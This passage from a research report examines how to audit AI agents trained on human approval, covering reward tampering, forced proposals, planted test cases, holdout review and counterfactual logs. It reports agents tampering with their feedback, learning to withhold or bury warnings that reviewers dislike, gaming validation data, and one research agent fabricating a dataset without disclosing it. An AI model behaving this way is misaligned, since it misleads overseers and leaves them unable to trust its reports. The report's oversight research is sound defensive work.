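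Uesato and colleagues prove this for a general case. Let δ be the supervisor's true approval of query *k*, let *c* be the amount that tampering adds, and let π(*k*) be the probability that the agent chooses *k*. In *policy gradient* training, which makes high-scoring choices more likely, the average update is proportional to:

E[(δ + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)]

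The last term splits into two factors because the agent chose its action and its query independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries always add to one. Tampering therefore does not affect the average update. The paper also proves that a second training method, *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score, eventually ranks actions by their true approval.

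The proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. The researchers consider this too strong for many real situations. It fails, for example, if an agent convinces its administrator that restarts are excellent, because that raises the score only for restarts. The proofs also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate and takes long-term consequences into account.

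The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
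| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering under both training methods. But more of the fall from 78% came from having the agent seek approval for each step rather than plan for later rewards. A program played the supervisor in these tests, so they don't show how well people would judge actions that the agent hadn't taken.

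Decoupled approval doesn't stop an agent from filtering its proposals, because the queries come from the agent's own policy. If the agent proposes a warning about backups once in a thousand times, only about one query in a thousand concerns that warning. And if the administrator dislikes the warning, accurate feedback teaches the agent to drop it.

The Q-learning version keeps a small minimum chance of asking about a random action, which resembles a forced proposal. That works when the agent chooses from a short, fixed list of actions. An agent built on a language model writes its own candidates, so it needs a stored list of them to draw from at random.

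### Testing the gatekeeper with planted cases

If a gatekeeper approves most forced proposals, the agent may have been withholding good ideas, or the gatekeeper may be approving everything. *Planted cases* help distinguish the two. These are fake proposals with a known right answer, such as a command that would obviously destroy data.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2026 with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

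Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the planted command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it had allowed.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than an administrator would be with a live database. But they also knew it was an evaluation, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't track anyone's attention through a session. Anthropic used the study to support making auto mode the default, but a catch rate this low among so many people is hard to dismiss.

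Inattention on this scale would distort an estimate based on forced proposals. If the server administrator read only half of the proposals and approved the rest, they would approve 594 of the 600 routine fixes and about 76% of the forced proposals instead of 52.5%. The estimated approval rate for all candidates would rise from 79.8% to 89.9%, even though the candidates were the same.

Planted cases make a correction possible. This administrator would approve about half of the planted commands, so the company could estimate how they would judge the withheld candidates if they read every one:

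(76.25% − 50%) ÷ (100% − 50%) = 52.5%

The correction assumes that people skip planted and forced proposals equally often, and it works poorly when they skip nearly everything. With an attentive administrator, 40 draws give an estimate of the withheld candidates' approval rate with a standard error of about 8 points. At the catch rate in Anthropic's study, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 29 points, making it almost useless. A company whose reviewers miss most planted cases should improve its reviewing before it audits the agent's filter.

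AWS also plants cases, but its honeypots test the agent rather than the gatekeeper. It keeps the results out of its production metrics, and planted prompts should also stay out of the approval record. If the administrator correctly rejected ten planted prompts, counting them as the agent's proposals would lower its approval rate from 98% to 96.4%.

### The cost to reviewers

Forty forced proposals add only 7% to the 600 that the administrator already reviews each month, but they are harder to judge. If a routine restart takes one minute to review and a contentious fix or a warning takes ten, the forced proposals add 400 minutes to the existing 600.

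Forced proposals could also make the other reviews worse. Forty a month is about two per working day. In Turan's model of reviewer fatigue, two extra reviews would lower an already tired administrator's chance of catching a dangerous action by four percentage points. The company can't avoid this by showing all the forced proposals in the morning, because the administrator would then judge them more carefully than the agent's ordinary proposals, and the two approval rates would not be comparable.

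Forced proposals are easiest to justify when a company is about to rely heavily on the approval record, for example to let an agent act alone. For a heavily used autocomplete tool like Cursor's Tab, where every forced suggestion interrupts the user, a very low rate may be enough.

### Candidates the agent never writes

The draw can pick only from the agent's list of candidates, so it misses ideas the agent has learned never to write down.

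The audit can therefore make a worse agent look better. Suppose the server agent stops writing warnings. Its list shrinks to 900 candidates, including the 300 contentious fixes it withholds. Drawing 30 of those fixes produces about 18 approvals, so the estimated approval rate for all candidates rises from 79.8% to 85.3%, and estimated recall rises from 74% to 77%. Training the agent on the results of forced proposals could encourage this, because leaving a weak candidate off the list would be the only way to keep it from being drawn.

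The agent could also hide its warnings in a longer list. If it added 3,600 worthless candidates to the 400 it withholds, a draw of 40 would contain one warning on average, and more than a third of draws would contain none. The estimate of 210 missed approvals would still be right on average, but its standard error would grow from about 30 to about 140. Removing duplicates and trivial candidates before the draw would help.

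A company needs an independent source to find candidates that the agent never wrote. An engineer or a different AI model could review the same alerts and diagnostics as the agent for a random sample of faults and list candidates. The company can then add any that the agent's list lacks before the draw. A copy of the same model would probably be a poor choice, because it may have learned to leave out the same candidates. Even a different model can miss some of the candidates that the agent misses, so finding nothing new would be only weak evidence that the agent's list is complete.

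A company can check for particular omissions by planting a fault instead of a proposal. For example, it could set up a test server whose backups will not restore and see whether the agent warns anyone. AWS's honeypots could work this way, since they already compare what an agent does with what it should do. But this method can test only for faults that someone thinks to plant.

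## Holdout review

Forced proposals show a company what its gatekeeper would approve, but not whether the gatekeeper is right. If the administrator wrongly rejects the server agent's warning about the backups, the estimate counts it as a bad proposal. In a *holdout review*, an independent reviewer checks a sample of cases, and the company keeps the results out of the agent's training and score. The company can have experts judge proposals a second time, follow what happens after the agent acts, or switch off the proposal filter for some users.

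### A second judgment by experts

The experts should see approved and rejected proposals mixed together, without knowing what the gatekeeper decided. If they saw only approved ones, they could find bad actions that the gatekeeper let through but not good ones that the gatekeeper turned down.

METR ran a similar check on the automated tests that score the SWE-bench benchmark. Four maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of those. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond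 to feedback.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 software issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. With so few cases, the true share of issues with a valid patch could be as high as 19%.

Experts can also run the work instead of reading it. An agent claimed that one rejected fix made a function in the build tool rsbuild two to seven times faster, but when Qi and colleagues reran it, the function was slower at every size they tried. The speed test the agent included would have failed only if the function became more than 2,000 times slower. The maintainers were right to reject that fix, but 6 of the 23 rejected claims held up, so maintainers may also have turned down some real improvements.

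When a company compares the experts' verdicts with the gatekeeper's, it should read the gatekeeper's comments too. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, describes an engineer who approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the precondition being met.

### Following what happens afterwards

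Approved actions have consequences that a company can measure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. The information available at merge time differed only slightly between pull requests that later had a fix and those that didn't, so an approval record would be a poor guide to which ones to check.

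*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times that rate, while the other three agents' revert rates were indistinguishable from the human rate. Codex also had a higher merge rate than Devin, so this is some evidence that its approvals reflect good work. But easy tasks could also lead to more merges and fewer reverts.

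Another common measure is how long code survives before someone changes it. Studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the method. The researchers analyzed 854,139 lines of merged code in 88 ways. When they counted every line as independent evidence, Devin's code appeared to be changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But one edit often changes many lines in the same project. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

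The result varied less with the choice of method for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot. Their code tended to last longer than human code, and the method mainly changed how much longer. A company should choose its measure before it sees the results, or it could pick whichever one favors its agent.

Harmful changes can also survive. The wavesurfer.js fix that never saved its data could stay in the code for years, because the software still works and is just no faster than before. Code may survive because nobody reads it, while developers change good code when they add features.

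Detecting slow harm requires a long follow-up. If the damage from bad changes appears at a constant rate and takes six months on average, a 30-day check will catch about 15% of it and a 90-day check about 39%. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor's Composer gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Feedback that fast can reveal an annoying edit but probably not one that corrupts a yearly report.

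A company can't observe the results of a rejected proposal, because the agent never carried it out. It can sometimes get the missing evidence with a test. For example, if an administrator dismisses an agent's warning about a backup, the company can restore that backup to a spare machine to see whether it works.

### Switching the filter off for some users

A company can also choose some teams at random and show them every candidate the agent generates. It can compare their results with those of the other teams, using measures such as hours of downtime or failed restores. If the unfiltered teams do better, the filter is withholding valuable proposals. If they do worse, the extra proposals may be taking up more attention than they are worth.

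This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge individual proposals. It also includes the effect of reviewer fatigue, which a few forced proposals would barely reveal. The company should assign whole teams rather than individual proposals, because a team that sees a warning may act on it across all its servers.

Al Awad and colleagues' trial compared results before and after the filter was introduced, so it could not separate the filter's effect from other changes. A randomly chosen unfiltered group would have separated them, but the trial had only nine regular users, too few to split.

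Detecting rare harms requires very large groups. Suppose 2% of filtered teams and 1% of unfiltered teams have a serious failure each quarter. A company would need about 2,300 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one quarter. A large software vendor might have that many customers, but most companies using an agent have fewer teams.

Some agents have no separate filter to switch off, because they learned in training not to generate certain proposals. For these agents, the comparison group would need a version of the agent trained without the reward for acceptance.

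### Keeping the results away from the agent

If a company rewards an agent for pleasing the holdout experts, the agent can learn what those experts like, just as it learned what the administrator liked. The experts' verdicts then stop being an independent check.

Operators can cause the same problem by hand. Suppose they score each of 20 filter settings on 100 holdout cases. All 20 are equally good, and 80% of the proposals they let through are sound. Each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the highest-scoring setting will score about 87% by luck alone. Real settings let through many of the same proposals, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

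*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why reusing a holdout is a problem. A holdout gives a fair test only if the model is independent of it. Each time analysts adjust the model in response to a holdout result, the model depends on the holdout a little more.

The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, limits what analysts learn from the holdout. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, analysts learn only that they are close. Otherwise, they get the holdout score with random noise added. This lets them reuse a holdout many times, provided they don't overfit too often.

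In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested repeated use of validation data by AI agents that built machine-learning models. Ordinary reuse did little harm. But when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize their score by any means, the agents' validation scores were more than 10% better than their scores on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

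In another test, agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. They did as well as agents that saw full scores, and the restriction also limits how misleading the results can be. With high probability, the gap between the measured and true accuracy of the *j*th improvement is at most

√(ln(2*N*<sub>j</sub> ÷ δ<sub>j</sub>) ÷ 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of holdout cases, *N*<sub>j</sub> is the number of possible sequences of yes-or-no answers up to that point, and δ<sub>j</sub> is the accepted chance of error. With 5,000 cases and 50 attempts, the limit grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. By the same formula, a company with only 500 cases would have limits of 7.5 and 14.9 points. A small holdout can therefore become too imprecise to test a 95% standard after a few rounds of tuning.

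A company can still fix faults that the holdout reveals, but it should then test the new version on fresh cases. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a strong safeguard, in which the researcher built the holdout only after the agent had finished its search, so the agent couldn't find the answers in its working folder.

### Verification bias

Companies are likely to check approved actions more often than rejected ones, because approved actions leave results to inspect. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. It arises when the result of a cheaper test influences which patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found this bias in 54% of them.

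*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients are scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

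That figure is too high because most patients with normal scans never had a biopsy. In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that scales up the biopsy results separately for patients with abnormal and normal scans. Two-thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 such patients. One in eight biopsies after normal scans found cancer, which implies 50 cancers among all 400 such patients. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

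In an approval record, the gatekeeper's decision corresponds to the scan and an expert's verdict to the biopsy. Suppose an administrator decides on 1,000 proposals, and the company checks half of the approved ones but only a tenth of the rejected.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 800 | 200 |
| Checked by experts | 400 | 20 |
| Sound, among those checked | 360 | 8 |
| Estimated sound, among all | 720 | 80 |

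Among the checked proposals, the administrator approved 360 of 368 sound ones, or 98%, and rejected only 12 of 52 unsound ones, or 23%. The administrator seems to approve nearly everything, good or bad. To correct this, let *A* and *R* be the numbers approved and rejected, and let *a* and *r* be the shares of each that experts found sound:

share of sound proposals approved = *Aa* ÷ (*Aa* + *Rr*)

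This gives 720 ÷ 800, or 90%. By the same method, the administrator rejected 120 of 200 unsound proposals, or 60%. The administrator is therefore stricter with both sound and unsound proposals than the unadjusted figures suggest.

The administrator in this example wrongly approved 80 proposals and wrongly rejected another 80. Because the two numbers are equal, the approval rate matches the share of proposals that are sound, at 80%, and a company might mistake that match for a sign of accurate review.

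The company can add withheld candidates as a third group. If the agent withheld another 400 candidates and experts find 24 sound ones in a random sample of 40, then about 240 sound candidates never reached the administrator. The agent and administrator together would have let through only 720 of 1,040 sound candidates, or 69%.

The correction can be very unstable when it is based on a few rejected cases. If the experts had found 5 sound proposals instead of 8 among the 20 rejected ones, the estimate would have risen from 90% to 94%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, because no patient with a negative result turned out to have the disease. A single such patient would have lowered the rate to 70%. A company should therefore check more of the rejected proposals, even though they are harder to assess.

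The method also assumes that chance alone determines which cases in each group get checked. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that the data can't show whether this is true. If experts review rejected proposals only after someone complains, sound proposals will probably be overrepresented among those they review. Choosing the proposals at random avoids this problem.

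Another bias arises when a company judges approved actions by their outcomes and rejected ones by expert opinion. In an example from de Groot and colleagues, doctors used X-rays to look for broken elbows in patients who failed a simple movement test, but usually only telephoned those who passed. A phone call can miss fractures that an X-ray would show. When the researchers based their estimate on X-rays alone, the movement test no longer met the standard for safely ruling out a fracture. A company should therefore report the results from each kind of check separately.

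### How far to trust the reviewers

Holdout review depends on experts who may disagree with one another. A common measure of agreement is *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers agree on 76% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.26 ÷ 0.50 = 0.52.

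Turan reports a kappa of 0.52 for three reviewers who rated the 125 difficult agent actions used in the fatigue model. The reviewers were language models assigned cautious, pragmatic and strict-compliance roles, so the result doesn't show how much human experts would disagree. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much risk to accept, and the assigned roles partly caused it.

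People can agree much more closely on a narrower question. In Qi and colleagues' study, two coders using a written definition reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a pull request fixed a performance problem. Holdout experts may agree more about whether a backup restores than about whether a proposal is "too risky".

The experts' errors also limit what a review can prove. If experts misjudge one case in ten at random, an agent whose proposals are all sound will score about 90%, below the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% threshold. Planted cases can reveal the experts' error rate as well as the gatekeeper's.

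Reviewers also need enough information to judge a request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, and the request looked harmless unless the reviewer knew the file contained raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

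| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. The last screen only reorganized the facts, and its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. The study was exploratory, with 20 volunteers per screen. Unsafe requests are probably much rarer in ordinary work than they were in the study.

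Across all requests, the approval rate fell from 73% with the short description to 55% with the last screen, while the share of correct decisions rose from 68% to 81%. So a company that gives its gatekeepers better information could see its agent's approval rate drop even though the agent is no worse.

Holdout experts should get the full log, including the diagnostics the agent used, or they may repeat the gatekeeper's mistakes. But if they disagree with the gatekeeper, the cause could be better judgment or better information. To find out which, a company could give a second group of experts only what the gatekeeper saw. If that group makes the same mistakes as the gatekeeper, a better approval screen would probably help more than a different gatekeeper.

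## Counterfactual logging

Random draws and expert reviews both need a list of the candidates the agent withheld. A *counterfactual log* supplies that list, along with each candidate's *propensity*, which is the known probability that it would reach the gatekeeper. A company can use the log to estimate how a different proposal filter would have performed, without having to install that filter.

### What a log entry contains

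For each situation, the log should contain:

- what the agent saw, such as the alert and the diagnostics
- every candidate, with the agent's evidence for it
- the filter's score for each candidate
- the filter's version and its decision on each candidate
- each candidate's propensity
- the gatekeeper's decision
- the later outcome

Suppose the server agent's filter submits every candidate with at least a 90% predicted chance of approval, and a random draw sends one in ten of the others to the administrator. Version 12 of the filter is running when an alert reports that a web application is using 94% of its memory. The entry might look like this:

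| Candidate | Predicted approval | Filter's decision | Propensity | Administrator's decision | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the application | 98% | Submit | 1 | Approved | Memory normal for six hours, then rose again |
| Move it to a larger machine | 60% | Withhold | 0.1 | None | Unknown |
| Report a memory leak in the latest release | 30% | Withhold, but drawn at random | 0.1 | Rejected | Engineer confirmed the leak nine days later |

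Without the draw, an ordinary approval record would contain one proposal and one approval. The full entry shows that the approved restart helped for only six hours and that the administrator was wrong to reject the leak report.

Analysts can use the scores to work out which candidates would have been submitted under a different threshold. The company should record each candidate's propensity at the time of the decision, because the next version of the filter may assign it a different one.

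*Brain API* (2026) compares a similar record with the log of an admission controller, software that accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. Auditors could answer all six of the paper's questions about a decision from the fuller record, but only two from the controller's log. That log holds one proposal and one verdict, so it can't show what else the system considered or why it rejected each alternative. The paper promotes the system it tests, so its choice of questions may favor the fuller record.

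AWS says operators should be able to trace "the alternatives considered" by an agent. But the audit record it describes covers the agent's reasoning, the tool it selected, the policy that applied, the result and the effect on the agent's trust score. The alternatives would appear only if the agent mentioned them in its reasoning.

### Estimating how another filter would have done

*Off-policy evaluation* uses decisions logged under one policy to estimate the results of another. Here, the policies are proposal filters. Let *N* be the number of candidates in the log, *p*<sub>i</sub> the propensity of candidate *i* when the agent made its decision, and *q*<sub>i</sub> the probability that the new filter would submit it. Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the result, such as an approval or the hours saved, with a result of zero for any candidate that never reached the gatekeeper. Then:

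estimated average result = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ *r*<sub>i</sub> × *q*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>i</sub>

This is the *inverse-propensity* formula. It scales up the drawn candidates the same way the estimates from forced proposals do, and also adjusts for how often the new filter would submit each one.

Suppose a log contains 23 candidates. The current filter submitted three, and the random draw picked two of the other 20. A new filter with a lower threshold would submit all 23.

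| Candidate the administrator saw | *p* | *q* | Weight (*q* ÷ *p*) | Approved | Hours saved | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stuck process | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Restart a web server | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Delete old log files | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Move a database to a larger machine | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Yes | 4 | 40 |
| Undo a software release | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | No | 0 | 0 |

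The new filter would save an estimated 42 hours, or about 1.8 per candidate, while the current filter's three proposals saved 2 hours. But the new filter's estimated approval rate is lower, at 12 out of 23 (52%) compared with 2 out of 3 (67%), so a company that chose between them by approval rate would keep the less useful one.

However, nearly all of the 42 hours come from one decision. If the administrator had rejected the larger machine, the estimate would have been 2 hours. If they had approved both drawn proposals and each had saved 4 hours, it would have been 82 hours.

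Small propensities make this problem worse. If the gatekeeper approves each of *N* candidates with probability *a* and every candidate has the same propensity *p*, the standard error of the estimated approval rate is √((*a* ÷ *p* − *a*²) ÷ *N*). The table shows this standard error for 1,000 candidates, each with a 50% chance of approval.

| Propensity | Candidates the gatekeeper sees, on average | Standard error |
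|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2.7 points |
| 0.1 | 100 | 6.9 points |
| 0.01 | 10 | 22.3 points |
| 0.001 | 1 | 70.7 points |

Analysts can make the estimate steadier by capping the weights, as Swaminathan and Joachims explain in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015). With a cap of 5, the larger machine would count for 20 hours instead of 40, and the estimate would fall from 42 hours to 22. But capping biases the estimate against filters that would submit rarely seen candidates.

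Swaminathan and Joachims also warn against choosing the policy with the best estimate, because some estimates are much noisier than others. If a company tests 50 filters on the same log, the winner may score highest because of one heavily weighted approval. They propose subtracting from each estimate a penalty that grows with its standard error, so a filter with a noisier estimate needs a higher one to be chosen.

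### A random threshold at Bing

Much of the early work on this method came from search advertising. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on Bing, where an ad needed a minimum score to appear in the most prominent position. For five weeks, the system multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and logged 22 million pages of search results.

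The researchers then used the log to estimate what other minimums would have done. The estimates closely matched the results from a second group of pages, where the minimum was about 18% lower. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

A proposal filter could use a random threshold in the same way. If it picks a threshold between 50% and 100% for each candidate, with every value equally likely, a candidate with a 90% predicted chance of approval has a propensity of 0.8, and one with a 60% chance has a propensity of 0.2. The server agent's warnings, at 30%, would still never reach the administrator, so the company would need a separate random draw for them.

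Bottou and colleagues also separate two sources of uncertainty. If the log has too few records, the company can keep collecting data in the same way. If the current filter rarely submits the kind of candidate that the new one would, collecting more data that way would help much less, so the company should randomize more.

Their estimates assume that users and advertisers don't react to the change. For an agent, the equivalent assumption is that the administrator would judge each proposal the same way after receiving many more. A looser filter could tire the administrator, so a company should still try the new filter on a few teams before adopting it everywhere.

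### Current practice

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) reports that technology firms do not routinely log propensities because calculating them takes a lot of computation when there are many items to choose from. The firms' algorithms often pick an item at random without calculating the exact probability of picking it.

Athey and colleagues propose a record that is easier to keep. For each item a user sees, the company logs at least one other item the user could have seen, and how likely the second was to be shown relative to the first. They designed this to measure how features of the content, such as a chatbot's friendliness, affect users. A company could use the same kind of record to learn whether administrators approve an agent's cautious proposals more often than its ambitious ones when the agent could have submitted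 either.

Companies can also choose their random draws more efficiently. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulates a recommendation system with 10,000 possible items and a new policy that would recommend only the best ten. A log of 1,000 recommendations drawn from the ten items with the highest predicted success was as accurate for evaluating the new policy as a log of 100,000 drawn uniformly from all the items.

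An auditor looking for missed warnings can't rely on this shortcut, because the predictions may have led the agent to withhold the warnings. Douglas and colleagues show that uniform draws protect best against a large error when nobody knows which policy the log will be used to evaluate or which actions will succeed.

### Why some randomness is necessary

A filter is *deterministic* if it always makes the same decision about the same candidate. Every candidate it withholds has a propensity of zero, so the inverse-propensity formula requires dividing by zero. A short proof shows that no other analysis of the log can supply the missing information about those candidates.

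The server agent submits 600 of its 1,000 candidates, and the administrator approves 588. Two administrators could make identical decisions on those 600 even if the first would have approved all 400 withheld candidates and the second would have rejected them all. Their logs would be the same, so any analysis of the log must give both the same estimate of the approval rate for all 1,000 candidates. But the true rate would be 98.8% with the first administrator and 58.8% with the second. These rates are 40 points apart, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 20 points for one of them.

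If a deterministic filter submits a share *c* of candidates, the worst-case error is at least (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, no matter how long the log is.

Analysts can make matters worse by ignoring the zeros. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi et al., 2026) proves that the standard formula then treats every option the old policy never chose as worthless. If the server company used this formula to test a filter that submits everything, it would estimate 588 approvals instead of the true 798. The error always counts against a looser filter, because the log has no results for the candidates that filter would add.

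Tanaka and colleagues note that large companies often use deterministic systems because randomizing among many options is inefficient and risky. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that standard methods can't evaluate the losing ads in online auctions because the highest bidder always wins.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) compares three ways to handle options a system has never tried. Analysts can exclude those options, predict their results from other data, or consider only new policies that stay close to the old one. The study found the last approach particularly effective for choosing a better policy. But a filter close to the current one would still withhold most of the same candidates, so an auditor wouldn't learn what those candidates were worth.

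Tanaka and colleagues get around the problem by using randomness in what users click. Even if a website always shows products in the same order, some users click on the lower ones. A company could similarly put withheld candidates in a list that the administrator can open. This would work only if the company could estimate how likely the administrator was to look at each candidate. Administrators in a hurry might also never open the list.

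Giving every candidate a tiny chance of selection can make an estimate less accurate. Douglas and colleagues show that in a small log, leaving out a rarely chosen action can reduce the total error, because one heavily weighted result can distort the whole estimate. But the company then learns nothing about that action, so if it wants to find missed warnings, it should give warnings a higher chance of selection instead.

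### Who writes the log

The propensities help only with candidates that appear in the log, so it matters who decides what goes into it. In *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026), the agent writes its own log. After each run, it records which smartphone reminders it reviewed, whether it decided to add, change, keep or remove each one, and why. Users can change what it records by editing a file of instructions. The log includes rejected options that an approval record would miss, but it omits any candidate that the agent forgets to mention or has learned not to mention.

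The software around an agent can keep a log that doesn't depend on the agent's account. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes code that runs automatically before and after an agent's function calls and records details such as the time, the session and the function's name. This log can catch an action the agent didn't report, but it doesn't include candidates the agent drops, because they never become function calls.

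It is probably best to run the filter outside the agent. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), several agents send their proposals to a separate "meta-agent", which accepts or declines them. Each decision produces exactly one log entry, with the reason for any refusal, and the system never deletes an entry. A server agent could similarly send every candidate to a separate program that applies the filter and writes the log.

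With the record in *Brain API*, auditors can check the system's choice by comparing it with the highest-ranked candidate that passed the policy rules. A match confirms that the system followed its rules, but not that the list of candidates was complete.

A model that has learned to hold back proposals may never generate some candidates, and even a perfect external log will miss those. Its reasoning may still mention an idea that it left off its list of candidates. The company should save that reasoning as the model produces it, because *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that analysts can't generally reconstruct it faithfully from saved states of the system.

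Another check uses the model's own randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Athey and colleagues suggest running a model several times on the same input to estimate how often it produces a given kind of response. If the server agent warns about a failed backup in 2 of 100 reruns, its propensity to give that warning is about 2%. If it gives no such warning in 100 reruns, the company can be 95% confident that the propensity is below about 3%. The company must have saved the original input, still have access to the same version of the model, and know which warning to look for.

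### Full logs of automated research

Automated research systems have a similar selection problem. They run many experiments and choose which to report, so readers of the final paper don't see the rest. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

In machine learning, the test data serve as the holdout, so researchers shouldn't use test scores to choose which experiment to report. To see whether the two systems did so, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects with five candidate experiments each, ranked by their scores on the training and validation data, which researchers use to develop a method. At first, the test scores followed the same ranking. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

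| | Test scores agree | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the bottom-ranked experiment | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked experiment | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the bottom-ranked experiment | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. Both systems were choosing partly by test score, and The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly.

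Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to identify projects with this flaw. Half of the 200 test projects had it. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 70.0%. The share of flawed projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while false alarms on sound projects rose only from 25% to 27%.

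Full records therefore helped considerably, though the auditor still missed a third of the flawed projects. The auditor received the logs and code together, so the improvement may not be due to the logs alone. A newer model might do better than the one in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where flaws may be rarer. If 5% of projects had the flaw, an auditor with these error rates would flag 29% of projects, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged projects would be sound. A company could use such an auditor to decide which of its agent's logs a person should read, but shouldn't treat each flag as proof.

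Some of the most useful evidence came from reading the records directly. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up a dataset instead of using the one it had received. It recorded in its log that this would speed up the work, but didn't disclose the substitution in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues caution that their methods may not detect misconduct that never appears in the logs.

### What the law requires

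Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, lists three purposes for these records: detecting risks, monitoring a system after its release, and helping the organizations that use the system supervise it.

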